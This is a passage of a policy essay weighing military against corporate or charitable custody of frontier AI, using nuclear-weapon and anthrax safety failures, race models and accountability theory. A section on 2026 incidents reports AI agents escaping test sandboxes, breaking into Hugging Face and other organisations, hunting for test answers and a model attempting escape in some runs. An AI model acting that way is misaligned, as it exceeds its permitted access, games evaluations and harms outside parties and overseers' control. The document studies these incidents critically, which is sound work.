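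Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, the civilian laboratory that engineered the weapons' safety devices, reviewed the accident in 1969. Bateman's *How the United States Narrowly Avoided "Nuclear Mishap"* summarises his findings that two of the bomb's four safety mechanisms did nothing in the air and a third failed during the fall. That left one effective barrier where engineers had counted four, and the National Security Archive notes that this barrier, a switch, had failed in other incidents. After the accident, the air force still kept flying bombers with nuclear weapons aboard. Arms Control Wonk (2013) dates the end of that practice to January 1968, when another B-52 crashed in Greenland.

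On the evening of 18 September 1980, an airman working on a Titan II missile at Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a wrench socket, which fell about 80 feet and pierced a fuel tank. The Encyclopedia of Arkansas' *Titan II Missile Explosion (1980)* records that a leak at the same silo in 1978 had already forced nearby residents to leave their homes. This time the air force evacuated the crew and then the neighbours, but it never got the leak under control. The silo exploded about eight and a half hours after the puncture, killing one airman, injuring 21 others and throwing the warhead several hundred feet. The warhead did not detonate, but nothing the crew did that night had protected it.

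On 30 August 2007, a B-52 carried six nuclear warheads from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana while everyone involved believed the missiles were unarmed. No equipment was faulty, but planners had swapped one set of missiles for another, and the crews' work documents still listed the old set. Four groups had to check the missiles before take-off, and none did so properly. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call* recounts that the aircraft then stood at Barksdale for nine hours until the crew unloading it followed the procedure and found the warheads.

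The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains how a system lost all four of its checks. Crews had begun moving equipment during the first inspection, which was supposed to take about 45 minutes and finish before anything else happened. A sheet of paper had replaced the signs and orange cones that used to mark unarmed missiles. The air force had also stopped using a signed handover form for bomber weapons, and its inspectors had missed the decline. The board thought that the same organisation had performed well for decades but lost its focus after the Cold War, despite at least ten years of credible warnings. A military that became good at handling AI could lose the skill in the same way.

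The army's case lasted longest, from 2004 to 2015. GAO's *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), by Congress's audit office, counts 575 shipments of live anthrax from Dugway Proving Ground in Utah over that period. They went to 194 laboratories and contractors, all of which believed the spores were dead. Dugway staff irradiated each batch to kill the spores, tested a sample and issued a "death certificate". In May 2015 a private company found live spores in its delivery and told the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the civilian public health agency. Dugway then retested its 33 remaining batches with a newer method and found live spores in 17.

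The U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015) judged that the shipments had not endangered the public, but it described a culture of complacency going back to at least 2008. Managers had played down earlier mishaps in reports to headquarters, and some staff had manipulated the documents used to certify that batches were dead. Inspectors came only every two or three years and did not examine how the laboratory produced the spores. Robert Work, then the deputy defence secretary, called the affair "a massive institutional failure", according to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*. The army's investigators nevertheless concluded that no person or institution was directly responsible. By March 2018 the department reported carrying out 18 of their 35 recommendations, but GAO found that it had no way to measure whether the changes worked.

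Civilian laboratories make similar mistakes. In 2014, the CDC may have exposed dozens of its own staff to live anthrax. So Dugway does not show that the army is worse than a civilian agency. It is still evidence against the idea that military discipline makes people follow safety rules year after year.

### How little a clean record proves

Defenders of military custody can reply that no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in about 80 years. That is a real achievement, but a simple calculation shows that it is only weak evidence about the size of the risk.

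Suppose that an accidental detonation has the same chance p every year and that the years are independent. The chance of n years without one is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that a clean record leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 80 years, this gives p ≈ 3.7%. Dividing 3 by the number of years gives roughly the same answer, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 80 clean years rule out a risk of 10% a year, but not one of 3%. With a risk of 1% a year, which would still be alarmingly high, 80 clean years would occur about 45% of the time.

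This figure is an upper limit, and the true risk may be far lower. The risk has changed over time, as engineers improved the weapons and bombers stopped carrying them on routine patrols. But the record alone cannot show that the risk is low enough. In the late 1960s, American officials adopted the standard that the whole arsenal should have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of an accidental detonation each year. Confirming this from the record would take about three million years without an accidental detonation.

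Some officials were more reassured by the safety record than they should have been. In the mid-1970s, according to the National Security Archive, Sandia's experts found that they could not calculate how unsafe some weapons were in a crash or a fire. Senior officials decided that more studies and gradual improvements were enough, because no accidental detonation had happened. The experts disagreed and named four weapons that needed urgent attention. Officials should have given more weight to near misses than to years without an accident. Goldsboro counts as a case without a detonation in the calculation above, but it also showed that after a crash, a single switch could be all that prevented a hydrogen bomb from detonating.

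The navy's reactors provide stronger evidence because there have been so many of them. Dividing 3 by 6,000 reactor-years gives an upper limit of 0.05% on the yearly risk of a serious accident per reactor. A custodian of AI could not gather evidence that quickly, since it would hold only a few frontier models at a time and each would differ from the last. If a military took over AI and had no serious accident for five years, the yearly risk could still be as high as 45%.

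The army's investigators pointed out that the only way to be certain a batch of anthrax contains no living spores is to test all of it, which leaves none to use. It is also impossible to test an AI model in every situation where it might be used, so a custodian has to decide how much remaining risk to accept.

### The AI companies' record in 2026

The companies have had safety incidents. Most of those in 2026 involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, during tests that were supposed to isolate the agents from the outside world.

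In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* describes a reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Hugging Face said the agents had opened five customer datasets, apparently looking for the test's answers, and reported no effect on other customers' material. The agents also ran code on dozens of the company's servers, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026).

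The most worrying part is that Hugging Face, the victim, told the public about the break-in before OpenAI, which ran the agents, knew it was responsible. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI noticed unusual activity only on 19 July, connected it to the break-in and admitted its role on 21 July.

Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that by late September OpenAI and outside researchers had disclosed more cases, in which OpenAI's agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, breached an Australian government website and tried to hack other sites, including American government ones. OpenAI paused some training as a result. California sued the company on 16 November, alleging that an agent escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours until human reviewers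 intervened. No court has yet tested these claims.

At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. *When AI finds the path you didn't know existed*, a TechRadar article by a manager at a security firm, attributes some of the year's incidents to human errors that left routes to the internet open while the models had been told that they were in a simulation. *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (Muncaster, 2026) reported a fourth case in September. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests between May and August, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk (2026).

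The evidence about Meta is weaker. In *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, an article on a small trade site, Cross (2026) says that Meta's agents also left a test environment and reached an outside organisation's systems in July or August. Cross adds that a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, a civilian government body, recorded unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. If that is right, the problem also occurs when a state runs the tests.

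Nobody knows the full number of incidents. Unnamed sources told Mills that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in ways an evaluator would consider a problem. But that figure includes failed attempts and tests in which staff were trying to provoke bad behaviour, and most of the cases had no known harmful effect outside the companies. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs in an experiment where it could not finish the task any other way. Even at such low rates, a company that does hundreds of thousands of test runs will record thousands of incidents.

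Comparing these totals with a handful of military accidents would be unfair. The companies count small failures that armed forces may never record, and none of their known incidents came close to the harm that one bomb at Goldsboro could have done. But the incidents show that the companies did not control their most capable systems, and the harm could grow as the systems become more capable. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in September that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

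### Would military drills work on AI?

A military would have to do better with the same models, and it developed its strongest safety methods on machines that people understood well. Rochlin and colleagues found that written procedures on an aircraft carrier were mostly a record of past errors. The procedures told crews what to avoid but not how to make the whole ship run smoothly. Sailors learned how to do that at sea, through trial and error and repetition, and had to relearn much of it when jets replaced propeller aircraft.

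This method works only if people can survive their mistakes and the machine stays the same long enough for them to master it. Frontier models may not meet either condition. Companies replace them within months, and AI executives told Mills that models often get past safeguards with techniques no human had thought of, which a checklist cannot cover. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) similarly argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that lessons from high-reliability research are of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

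Experience with other dangerous machines may not help a military much either. When the Soviet Union was fitting out its first large nuclear carrier, Rochlin and colleagues expected its navy to need several training periods of two or three years each, and to lose lives in the process unless it was very lucky. The Soviet navy had plenty of experience with ships, but not with that kind. A military that took over frontier AI would be similarly inexperienced with the technology, while the companies' engineers, despite their failures, already have some practice with it.

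Some military habits would still help. If any junior member of staff could stop a training run, as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop flights, an escape noticed within minutes would not have to continue for two hours. Checks would also help if they were independent. If a custodian used several copies of one model to monitor another, the copies might all miss the same thing, just as a single crash disabled several of the safety mechanisms at Goldsboro. But a company can adopt these habits without giving the model to a military, so they do little to support premise 3.

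### Who finds out about accidents

The unloading crew at Barksdale, the company that received Dugway's anthrax and Hugging Face each discovered someone else's mistake. People outside a dangerous system therefore need to be able to notice errors and be free to report them, and military secrecy makes both harder.

The public knew about the Goldsboro crash in 1961, but Jones's assessment of how close the bomb had come to exploding appeared only in 2013, after the journalist Eric Schlosser obtained it through a freedom-of-information request. At Damascus, the county sheriff learned from military radio that the explosion had thrown the warhead clear of the silo, according to NZPA-AP's *N-warhead blown clear*. The air force's full account of the Minot flight is classified. Even inside the government, the armed services were reluctant to share accident data with the Sandia physicist who reviewed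 weapon safety in 1959. The navy's reactor programme shows that secrecy does not always prevent learning, but secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a programme is safe or has just been lucky.

Companies disclose accidents more quickly than militaries do, though the law requires it less often than one might expect. California's new law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. MeriTalk reports that in mid-October a White House task force was still considering whether to make incident reports mandatory. California's complaint alleges that OpenAI had told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had made only 27 public. Companies have a harder time hiding accidents mainly because victims can talk to the press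 and courts can demand company files, while a military can often classify the evidence.

So premise 3 holds for one exceptional programme but not for armed forces in general, and nobody has shown that even that programme's methods would work on AI. Dugway suggests that a military custodian would need an independent regulator as well as discipline. In August 2015 the CDC suspended the laboratory's registration to handle anthrax, and then to handle every other dangerous germ on the federal list. It could do this because the army's laboratories were subject to the same rules as private ones and the CDC did not answer to the army.

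## How profit, charitable purpose and military mission shape what a custodian does

A custodian's purpose largely determines how fast it develops a dangerous technology and how it uses it, while safety rules govern how it runs the technology. Premise 4 is that a military's purpose, defending the country, is closer to the public good than profit is, and that a military has means that charities lack. Every candidate claims a good purpose, so a more useful comparison is what each one does when pursuing its purpose requires sacrifices.

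### What the market pays for

An AI company earns most of its money from its newest models. Anthropic disclosed in its IPO prospectus that more than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. The article also cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that freely downloadable models trail paid ones by only about four months. A company that released nothing for six months would therefore soon be charging for models similar to those available for free.

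Competition encourages some kinds of safety, because customers want models that work reliably and keep their data private. When Google's Gemini 3 impressed users in late 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* (2025) reports that OpenAI put off work on advertising, shopping tools and health agents to make ChatGPT faster and more reliable.

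A company has much less reason to prevent harm to people who are not its customers. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A company can lose no more than everything it owns, so most of the cost of such a disaster would fall on other people. A company that cared only about profit would therefore spend too little on preventing one.

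Investors add to the pressure to hurry. Anthropic's quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, and TechCentral.ie reports that expectations of its value fell from $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi partly blames the slow quarter on models that users liked less than OpenAI's. If that is right, a few months of weaker models contributed to a paper loss of about half a trillion dollars for the company's owners.

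Anthropic still went ahead with the share sale in November, at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had first planned. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026) reports a record total of $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders who sold some of their shares. Investors reportedly ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, even though the prospectus contained 93 pages of risks. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

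The new shareholders cannot force Anthropic to move faster, because the founders and a trust outvote them. Its computing bills may put more pressure on it than the shareholders do. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it owes however its business does. That is nearly 13 years of sales at the pace of early 2026, or about five years at the annualised rate of $81 billion it reached in October. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026) puts all its computing and infrastructure commitments at about $900.9 billion. A custodian with such debts can afford to stop for weeks, but probably not for years.

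### Promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, included a promise to pause development if its safety measures were not ready. A new version dropped that promise on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The argument for the change is that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will build the most advanced AI. But the change also lets the company continue when its rivals are close, which is when it is most tempted to neglect safety.

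Six months later, both leading companies did pause. OpenAI suspended some reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful attempts) for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

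OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) explains that in the company's own tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

The pauses are fairly weak evidence of restraint. They came after the companies' agents had broken into other organisations, they mostly lasted weeks, and the companies themselves decided when to resume. The shelved release is stronger evidence, because OpenAI gave up income from a new model in a market where customers pay mainly for new models. Still, it had an earlier version of Astra to sell, and customers may not want a model that exceeds its instructions.

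These cases suggest that companies will stop for a danger they have already seen, if they can bear the loss. The promise that Anthropic dropped covered a harder case, in which a company that stopped might lose its place among the leaders. Dario Amodei called in September for the whole industry to slow down, but thezvi interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic won't do so on its own. In the prospectus, Anthropic also concedes that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" relative to less constrained competitors.

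### What happened to OpenAI's charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a charity that would be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Its backers, including Altman and Elon Musk, pledged $1 billion, but OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it created a for-profit arm to raise the money it needed for computers and staff. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, any further profit would go to the charity, and the charity's board kept control. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and billions more later.

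The board used its control on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares. Altman returned in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

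A law firm that reviewed the affair concluded that it arose from a breakdown in trust, not from worries about safety, so the charity was not trying to stop a dangerous product. But the affair shows that legal control over an AI lab gives its holder little power if the staff can leave for a richer company that will give them computers.

In October 2025 OpenAI restructured again and removed the limits on investors' profits. The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, slightly less than Microsoft's 27%. The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and its safety committee can halt a release. Its stake was worth about $130 billion at the time, which made it one of the richest charities in the world. But because its wealth is in OpenAI shares, slowing the company down would probably leave the foundation with less money for its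 other charitable work.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company, which has never been a charity, as a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh shareholders' financial interests against both the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose, which for Anthropic is developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The directors decide how much weight each gets.

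The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to act as a check on Anthropic's leaders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* says it should have five independent trustees with no financial interest in the company. The trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. It cannot directly dismiss Dario Amodei, the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but it could choose directors who would.

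Anthropic's seven founders have 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Thezvi adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The arrangement therefore protects Anthropic from its investors better than it protects the public from the founders. That may be fine while the founders care about safety, but it depends heavily on their character. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that once most of the founders have left, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover.

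Amazon and Google each own roughly a tenth of Anthropic, through shares without general voting rights. They also supply its computers and resell its models. According to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted by thezvi, Anthropic plans to spend $110 billion with Amazon and $111 billion with Google. A company that depended so heavily on two suppliers would find it hard to ignore them, whatever its trustees thought.

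### Can a charity pay for frontier computing?

Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the first half of 2026, according to International Business Times' *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. That is about $49 million a day. The Allen Institute for AI, one of the best-known non-profit developers, announced $152 million in funding from the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia in 2025, which would cover about three days. Even the Gates Foundation's entire 2026 budget of about $9 billion would cover only about six months.

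A charity would not need to spend quite as much as Anthropic, because part of Anthropic's spending goes to answering customers' questions. It could save even more by guarding a finished model instead of training new ones, but that model would stay at the frontier only until somebody else trained a better one.

To stay at the frontier, a charity would have to attract investors, sell its services or rely on government money. Investors and customers would bring back the pressures that charitable status was supposed to remove, as they did at OpenAI. A charity that relied on government money would depend on the state and differ little from a civilian agency. No charity has yet paid for frontier computing without sharing control with the people who supplied the money. So premise 4, that charities lack the means, is true.

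### What the Pentagon wants from AI

On 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth signed the Pentagon's AI strategy (Department of War, 2026), one of three memoranda issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In it, he orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force and describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins".

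The memorandum launches seven projects. Three concern fighting, including one to develop AI agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it). Two concern intelligence, and one of these is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The last two would spread AI through the department's ordinary work. A classified annex lists further projects. All seven are for the department's own soldiers and staff, not the public.

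Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a model pursue what its developers intend, though Hegseth does not define the word and may have meant something looser. His other orders also put speed first. He wants troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and he sets up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Companies in a hurry are also tempted to put speed first, but they rarely make it written policy.

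This is the policy of one administration. In 2020 the same department adopted ethical principles that required people to be able to switch off AI systems that behaved in unintended ways. A military can therefore take different attitudes to risk while keeping the same mission, and its civilian leaders can change that attitude within a few years. A future defence secretary could restore a cautious policy, but anyone who gave a military custody because it was cautious could not rely on it to stay cautious.

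Kevin Frazier, a law professor, argues in *Avoiding a Military-AI Complex* (2024) that directing AI mainly towards national security would delay uses such as detecting disease and making cars safer. More than 42,000 people died in motor accidents in the United States in 2022, so even a short delay to safer cars could result in thousands of deaths. He accepts that some military work would eventually have civilian uses, but thinks there would be more of them if civilian needs came first.

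### Deterrence as a public good

Defenders of a military custodian can reply that deterrence is a public good. An army that deters an invasion protects everyone in the country, including those who paid nothing for it, and protecting one person does not reduce the protection others receive. Markets supply too little of such goods because companies cannot charge everyone who benefits. Patrick Sullivan, then a US Army lieutenant colonel, argued around 2017 in the Army War College's War Room that technology companies would pursue profit and shareholder value even when these conflicted with the nation's interests.

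A military also doesn't need to sell anything, so it could lock away a dangerous model for two years without missing a payment or upsetting shareholders. Anthropic could not easily do that.

The US military built the satellite navigation system GPS to guide its own forces, still runs it, and lets the whole world use the signal for free. But it made the civilian signal less accurate until President Clinton ordered it to stop in May 2000. This suggests that a military can be a generous custodian when sharing does it little harm and civilian leaders insist. Sharing advanced AI would be harder, because a model that helps a chemist design medicines might also help an enemy design weapons.

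Deterrence also mainly benefits the country that has it and that country's allies. An AI that made one country feel safe might frighten its neighbours into building their own. Transformative AI would affect everybody, and a given military has no duty to serve foreigners, who are most of the people affected. The army of a country planning an invasion doesn't provide a public good. So premise 4 is plausible for a defensive power facing a real threat, but much less so for armed forces in general.

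### Could a military build frontier models?

The United States spends close to a trillion dollars a year on defence, so money would not stop its military from training frontier models. But Hegseth's memorandum relies on private companies' models, and on the "hundreds of billions" that they and their investors are putting into AI, rather than proposing that the military train its own. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* reports that the department's own technology chief has stressed how slow it was even to use AI.

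The military would find it harder to recruit people than to get money. The law caps most federal salaries below $200,000 a year, while each of Anthropic's seven founders was worth about $20 billion at the price of the share sale. Hegseth has ordered the department to use special pay rates and to plan how to hire AI staff. In 2025 the army made four technology executives part-time reserve officers. These measures could bring in some good people, but Anthropic alone employs about 5,300 people.

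Some researchers would refuse to work for a military at any salary. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a protest against Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. During the Manhattan Project, General Groves wanted to make the scientists at Los Alamos army officers, but some of the physicists he needed objected, so the scientists worked there as civilians. The war against Germany gave them a strong reason to join, and a peacetime AI project might not offer one.

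The Pentagon would get a frontier model most quickly by taking over a company's model, computers and staff. It would then depend on people who had chosen to work for a company and might leave, as OpenAI's employees threatened to do in 2023. Outside the United States and China, few armed forces would have a leading company to take over, so most would have to start from published models.

### Fewer teams, more hostile teams

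Military custody would also change how other developers behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies such effects with a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI.

In the model, n teams compete. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

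Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se to the team, so it expects to gain εse/µ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster, which costs it ε/n. When no team can do better by changing its safety level, the gain equals the cost:

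se/µ = 1/n, so s = µ/(en)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. With two or more teams, the risk for a given µ depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If a merger cuts the number of teams from four to two, the risk falls unless enmity at least doubles.

Armstrong and colleagues also give formulas for when teams know only their own capability and when they know everyone's. The table uses all three formulas with µ = 1. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts.

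| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

Suppose the Pentagon merges all the American developers into one project, leaving a single foreign rival. If there were five teams before the merger and enmity stays at 0.5, the risk falls in every column. If the merger doubles enmity to 1, most of that benefit disappears, and the risk in the last column hardly changes. If there were only three teams before the merger, doubling enmity means the merger raises the risk in every column. Military custody is therefore most likely to reduce the danger when it replaces many developers and does little to alarm the remaining rival.

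A Pentagon takeover would probably alarm the rival, though. A country that loses a military race may fear for its independence, which is more serious than the money a company loses in a commercial race. Hegseth writes in his memorandum of an "AI arms race" and of dominance over adversaries, and a foreign government that read it would have good reason to see a takeover as preparation for war. But American and Chinese developers are already rivals, so enmity may be high whoever is in charge. Governments, unlike companies, can also make treaties. Frazier notes that Kennedy agreed a nuclear test ban with the Soviet Union within a year of the Cuban missile crisis.

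In the model, secrecy can raise or lower the risk. The risk is lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but a military will know its own. Its secrecy can only move the race from the last column, where teams know each other's capabilities, towards the one before it, where each team knows only its own. That raises the risk when enmity is 0.5 and makes no difference when enmity is 1. Secrecy lowers the risk when capability counts for much more than cutting corners. Having more teams can also help then, if each knows only its own capability. With µ = 5 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two, because the most capable team wins, only weak teams take large risks, and all five are unlikely to be weak.

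If every team's capability is known, the leading team's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, capped at 1. Anthropic reasons similarly in its revised policy, treating a significant lead as what makes a pause feasible.

The model leaves a lot out. It assumes the same enmity between all teams, although two American companies probably fear each other less than either fears a Chinese military project. In that case, merging the American companies would remove the milder rivalries and leave the most dangerous one. A reader commenting on LessWrong's page *AI arms race* proposes adding a government regulator, which could make every team take more precautions without merging any of them. A civilian agency could also run a merged project just as well as an army could. It would reduce the number of teams just as much, and might look less threatening to the remaining rival.

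## Who can hold each custodian to account

A custodian can drift away from a good purpose, so somebody needs to be able to check what it does. Premise 5 is that armed forces answer to elected leaders and will not turn on them. The first half, which concerns accountability, is mostly true of the American military. But a military can obey its elected leaders while hiding what it does from everyone else, including voters.

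### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens gave an influential definition of accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a regulator. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

A custodian can meet part of this definition and still escape accountability. A company that publishes a safety report has explained itself, but most readers can't question it or penalise it. The Pentagon failed all eight of its annual financial audits from 2018 to 2025 and had to answer for the failures in Congress, yet Congress kept funding it generously. Even a careful custodian is unaccountable if nobody can question it, and nobody will be able to question a careless successor either.

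### The military's forums

The US military answers to more people and institutions than any AI company does. Commanders can send soldiers to a court martial, and the president can dismiss commanders. Congress sets the military's budget and summons officials, and the Senate confirms senior officers. An inspector general inside the Defense Department investigates waste and misconduct, and courts can strike down unlawful decisions.

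Classification weakens almost all of these checks. It can hide what a model can do, whom soldiers use it on and how often it goes wrong. For the most secret programmes, the law lets the defence secretary limit briefings to the chair and the senior opposition member of each of the four main defence committees. If the military ran a frontier model as such a programme, only those eight people in Congress might be able to ask about it.

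The secretary can also stop the inspector general from investigating sensitive operations, although Congress must be told. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the department's inspector general and more than a dozen others. A federal judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors.

Courts often accept the armed forces' claims that information is secret. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued the government. The air force refused to hand over its accident report. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted, without reading the report, that it might contain military secrets. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and revealed very little about the equipment. The case is still the main precedent for the state secrets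 privilege, which lets the government withhold evidence from a trial.

All these forums depend on an elected legislature and independent courts, so even in a democracy, a military is less accountable where those institutions are weak. China's armed forces answer to the Communist Party, so an outsider there has almost no one to complain to.

### Why soldiers obey

Scholars of civil-military relations disagree about what keeps armed forces obedient. The classic account is *The Soldier and the State* (1957), by the American political scientist Samuel Huntington, which distinguishes two kinds of civilian control. Under subjective control, one civilian group gains power over the military and makes the officers share its politics. Under objective control, which Huntington preferred, civilians set the goals and let officers run military matters, and in return the officers stay out of politics. This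 works if officers are professionals, with their own expertise, a sense of duty to society and a shared code that they enforce on one another.

Huntington's bargain suits tanks better than AI because it depends on a fairly clear line between military and political matters, and a model that can write code, plan raids or read a nation's email has uses on both sides. Civilians who left officers alone to run such a model would also leave them some political decisions. And because officers' expertise is in fighting, on this theory they have no special claim to judge how a machine-learning system should behave.

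Peter Feaver, another American political scientist, challenged Huntington in *Armed Servants* (2003). Huntington had expected the United States to struggle to sustain a large Cold War military unless American society became more sympathetic to military values. Feaver argued that society had not become more sympathetic, yet the military stayed large and obedient. He thought this was partly because civilians had watched it closely.

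Feaver borrowed a principal-agent model from economics, where it describes an employer (the principal) who cannot see everything a worker (the agent) does. In Feaver's version, civilian leaders are the principal and the armed forces are the agent. The military can "work", by doing what civilians want in the way they want it, or it can "shirk", which includes carrying out an order slowly, leaking information to undermine it, or showing ministers only the options that generals prefer. Civilians choose how closely to monitor the military, and the military weighs what it would gain by shirking against its chances of getting caught and punished.

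An invented example shows how secrecy can change the result. Suppose a commander has orders not to run a model on certain data. Evading the order is worth 10 to him, and punishment would cost him 40. If p is the chance of detection and punishment always follows, he does best to comply when

40p > 10, so p > 25%

Suppose an officer gains 10 from evading an order and faces a punishment of 40 if caught. With a 50% chance of detection, the expected punishment is 20, so he complies. If classification cuts that chance to 20%, the expected punishment falls to 8, and he evades the order. His superiors could restore compliance by raising the punishment above 50, but only if someone imposes it. If officials punish only half of the cases they detect, a 50% chance of detection deters no better than a 25% chance with certain punishment.

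Many officers obey from duty rather than calculation, which we can include in the model by reducing what they gain from evasion. If this commander gained only 2, a detection chance just above 5% would be enough to deter evasion. So Huntington's professionalism and Feaver's monitoring can partly replace each other, and secrecy is most dangerous where professional standards are weak or don't yet exist, as with frontier AI, for which nobody has had time to develop settled military standards.

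Neither theory protects the public from the civilians in charge. If a defence secretary wants to use AI to watch his political opponents, a perfectly obedient military makes it easier. Feaver says civilians have a right to be wrong, meaning that soldiers should carry out lawful policies they consider mistaken. That principle helps prevent military rule, but it leaves legislators, judges and voters to deal with a minister who misuses the technology, which they can do only if they find out about it.

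### What can happen to a company

A company has no commander above it, and the United States has no federal regulator that licenses frontier models. Those who can hold a company to account mostly act after something has gone wrong. People it harms and state governments can sue it, and prosecutors can charge its managers. A company with public shareholders, which Anthropic now has, also faces lawsuits if it misleads investors. But the founders can outvote those shareholders, who mainly want to know about risks to their money.

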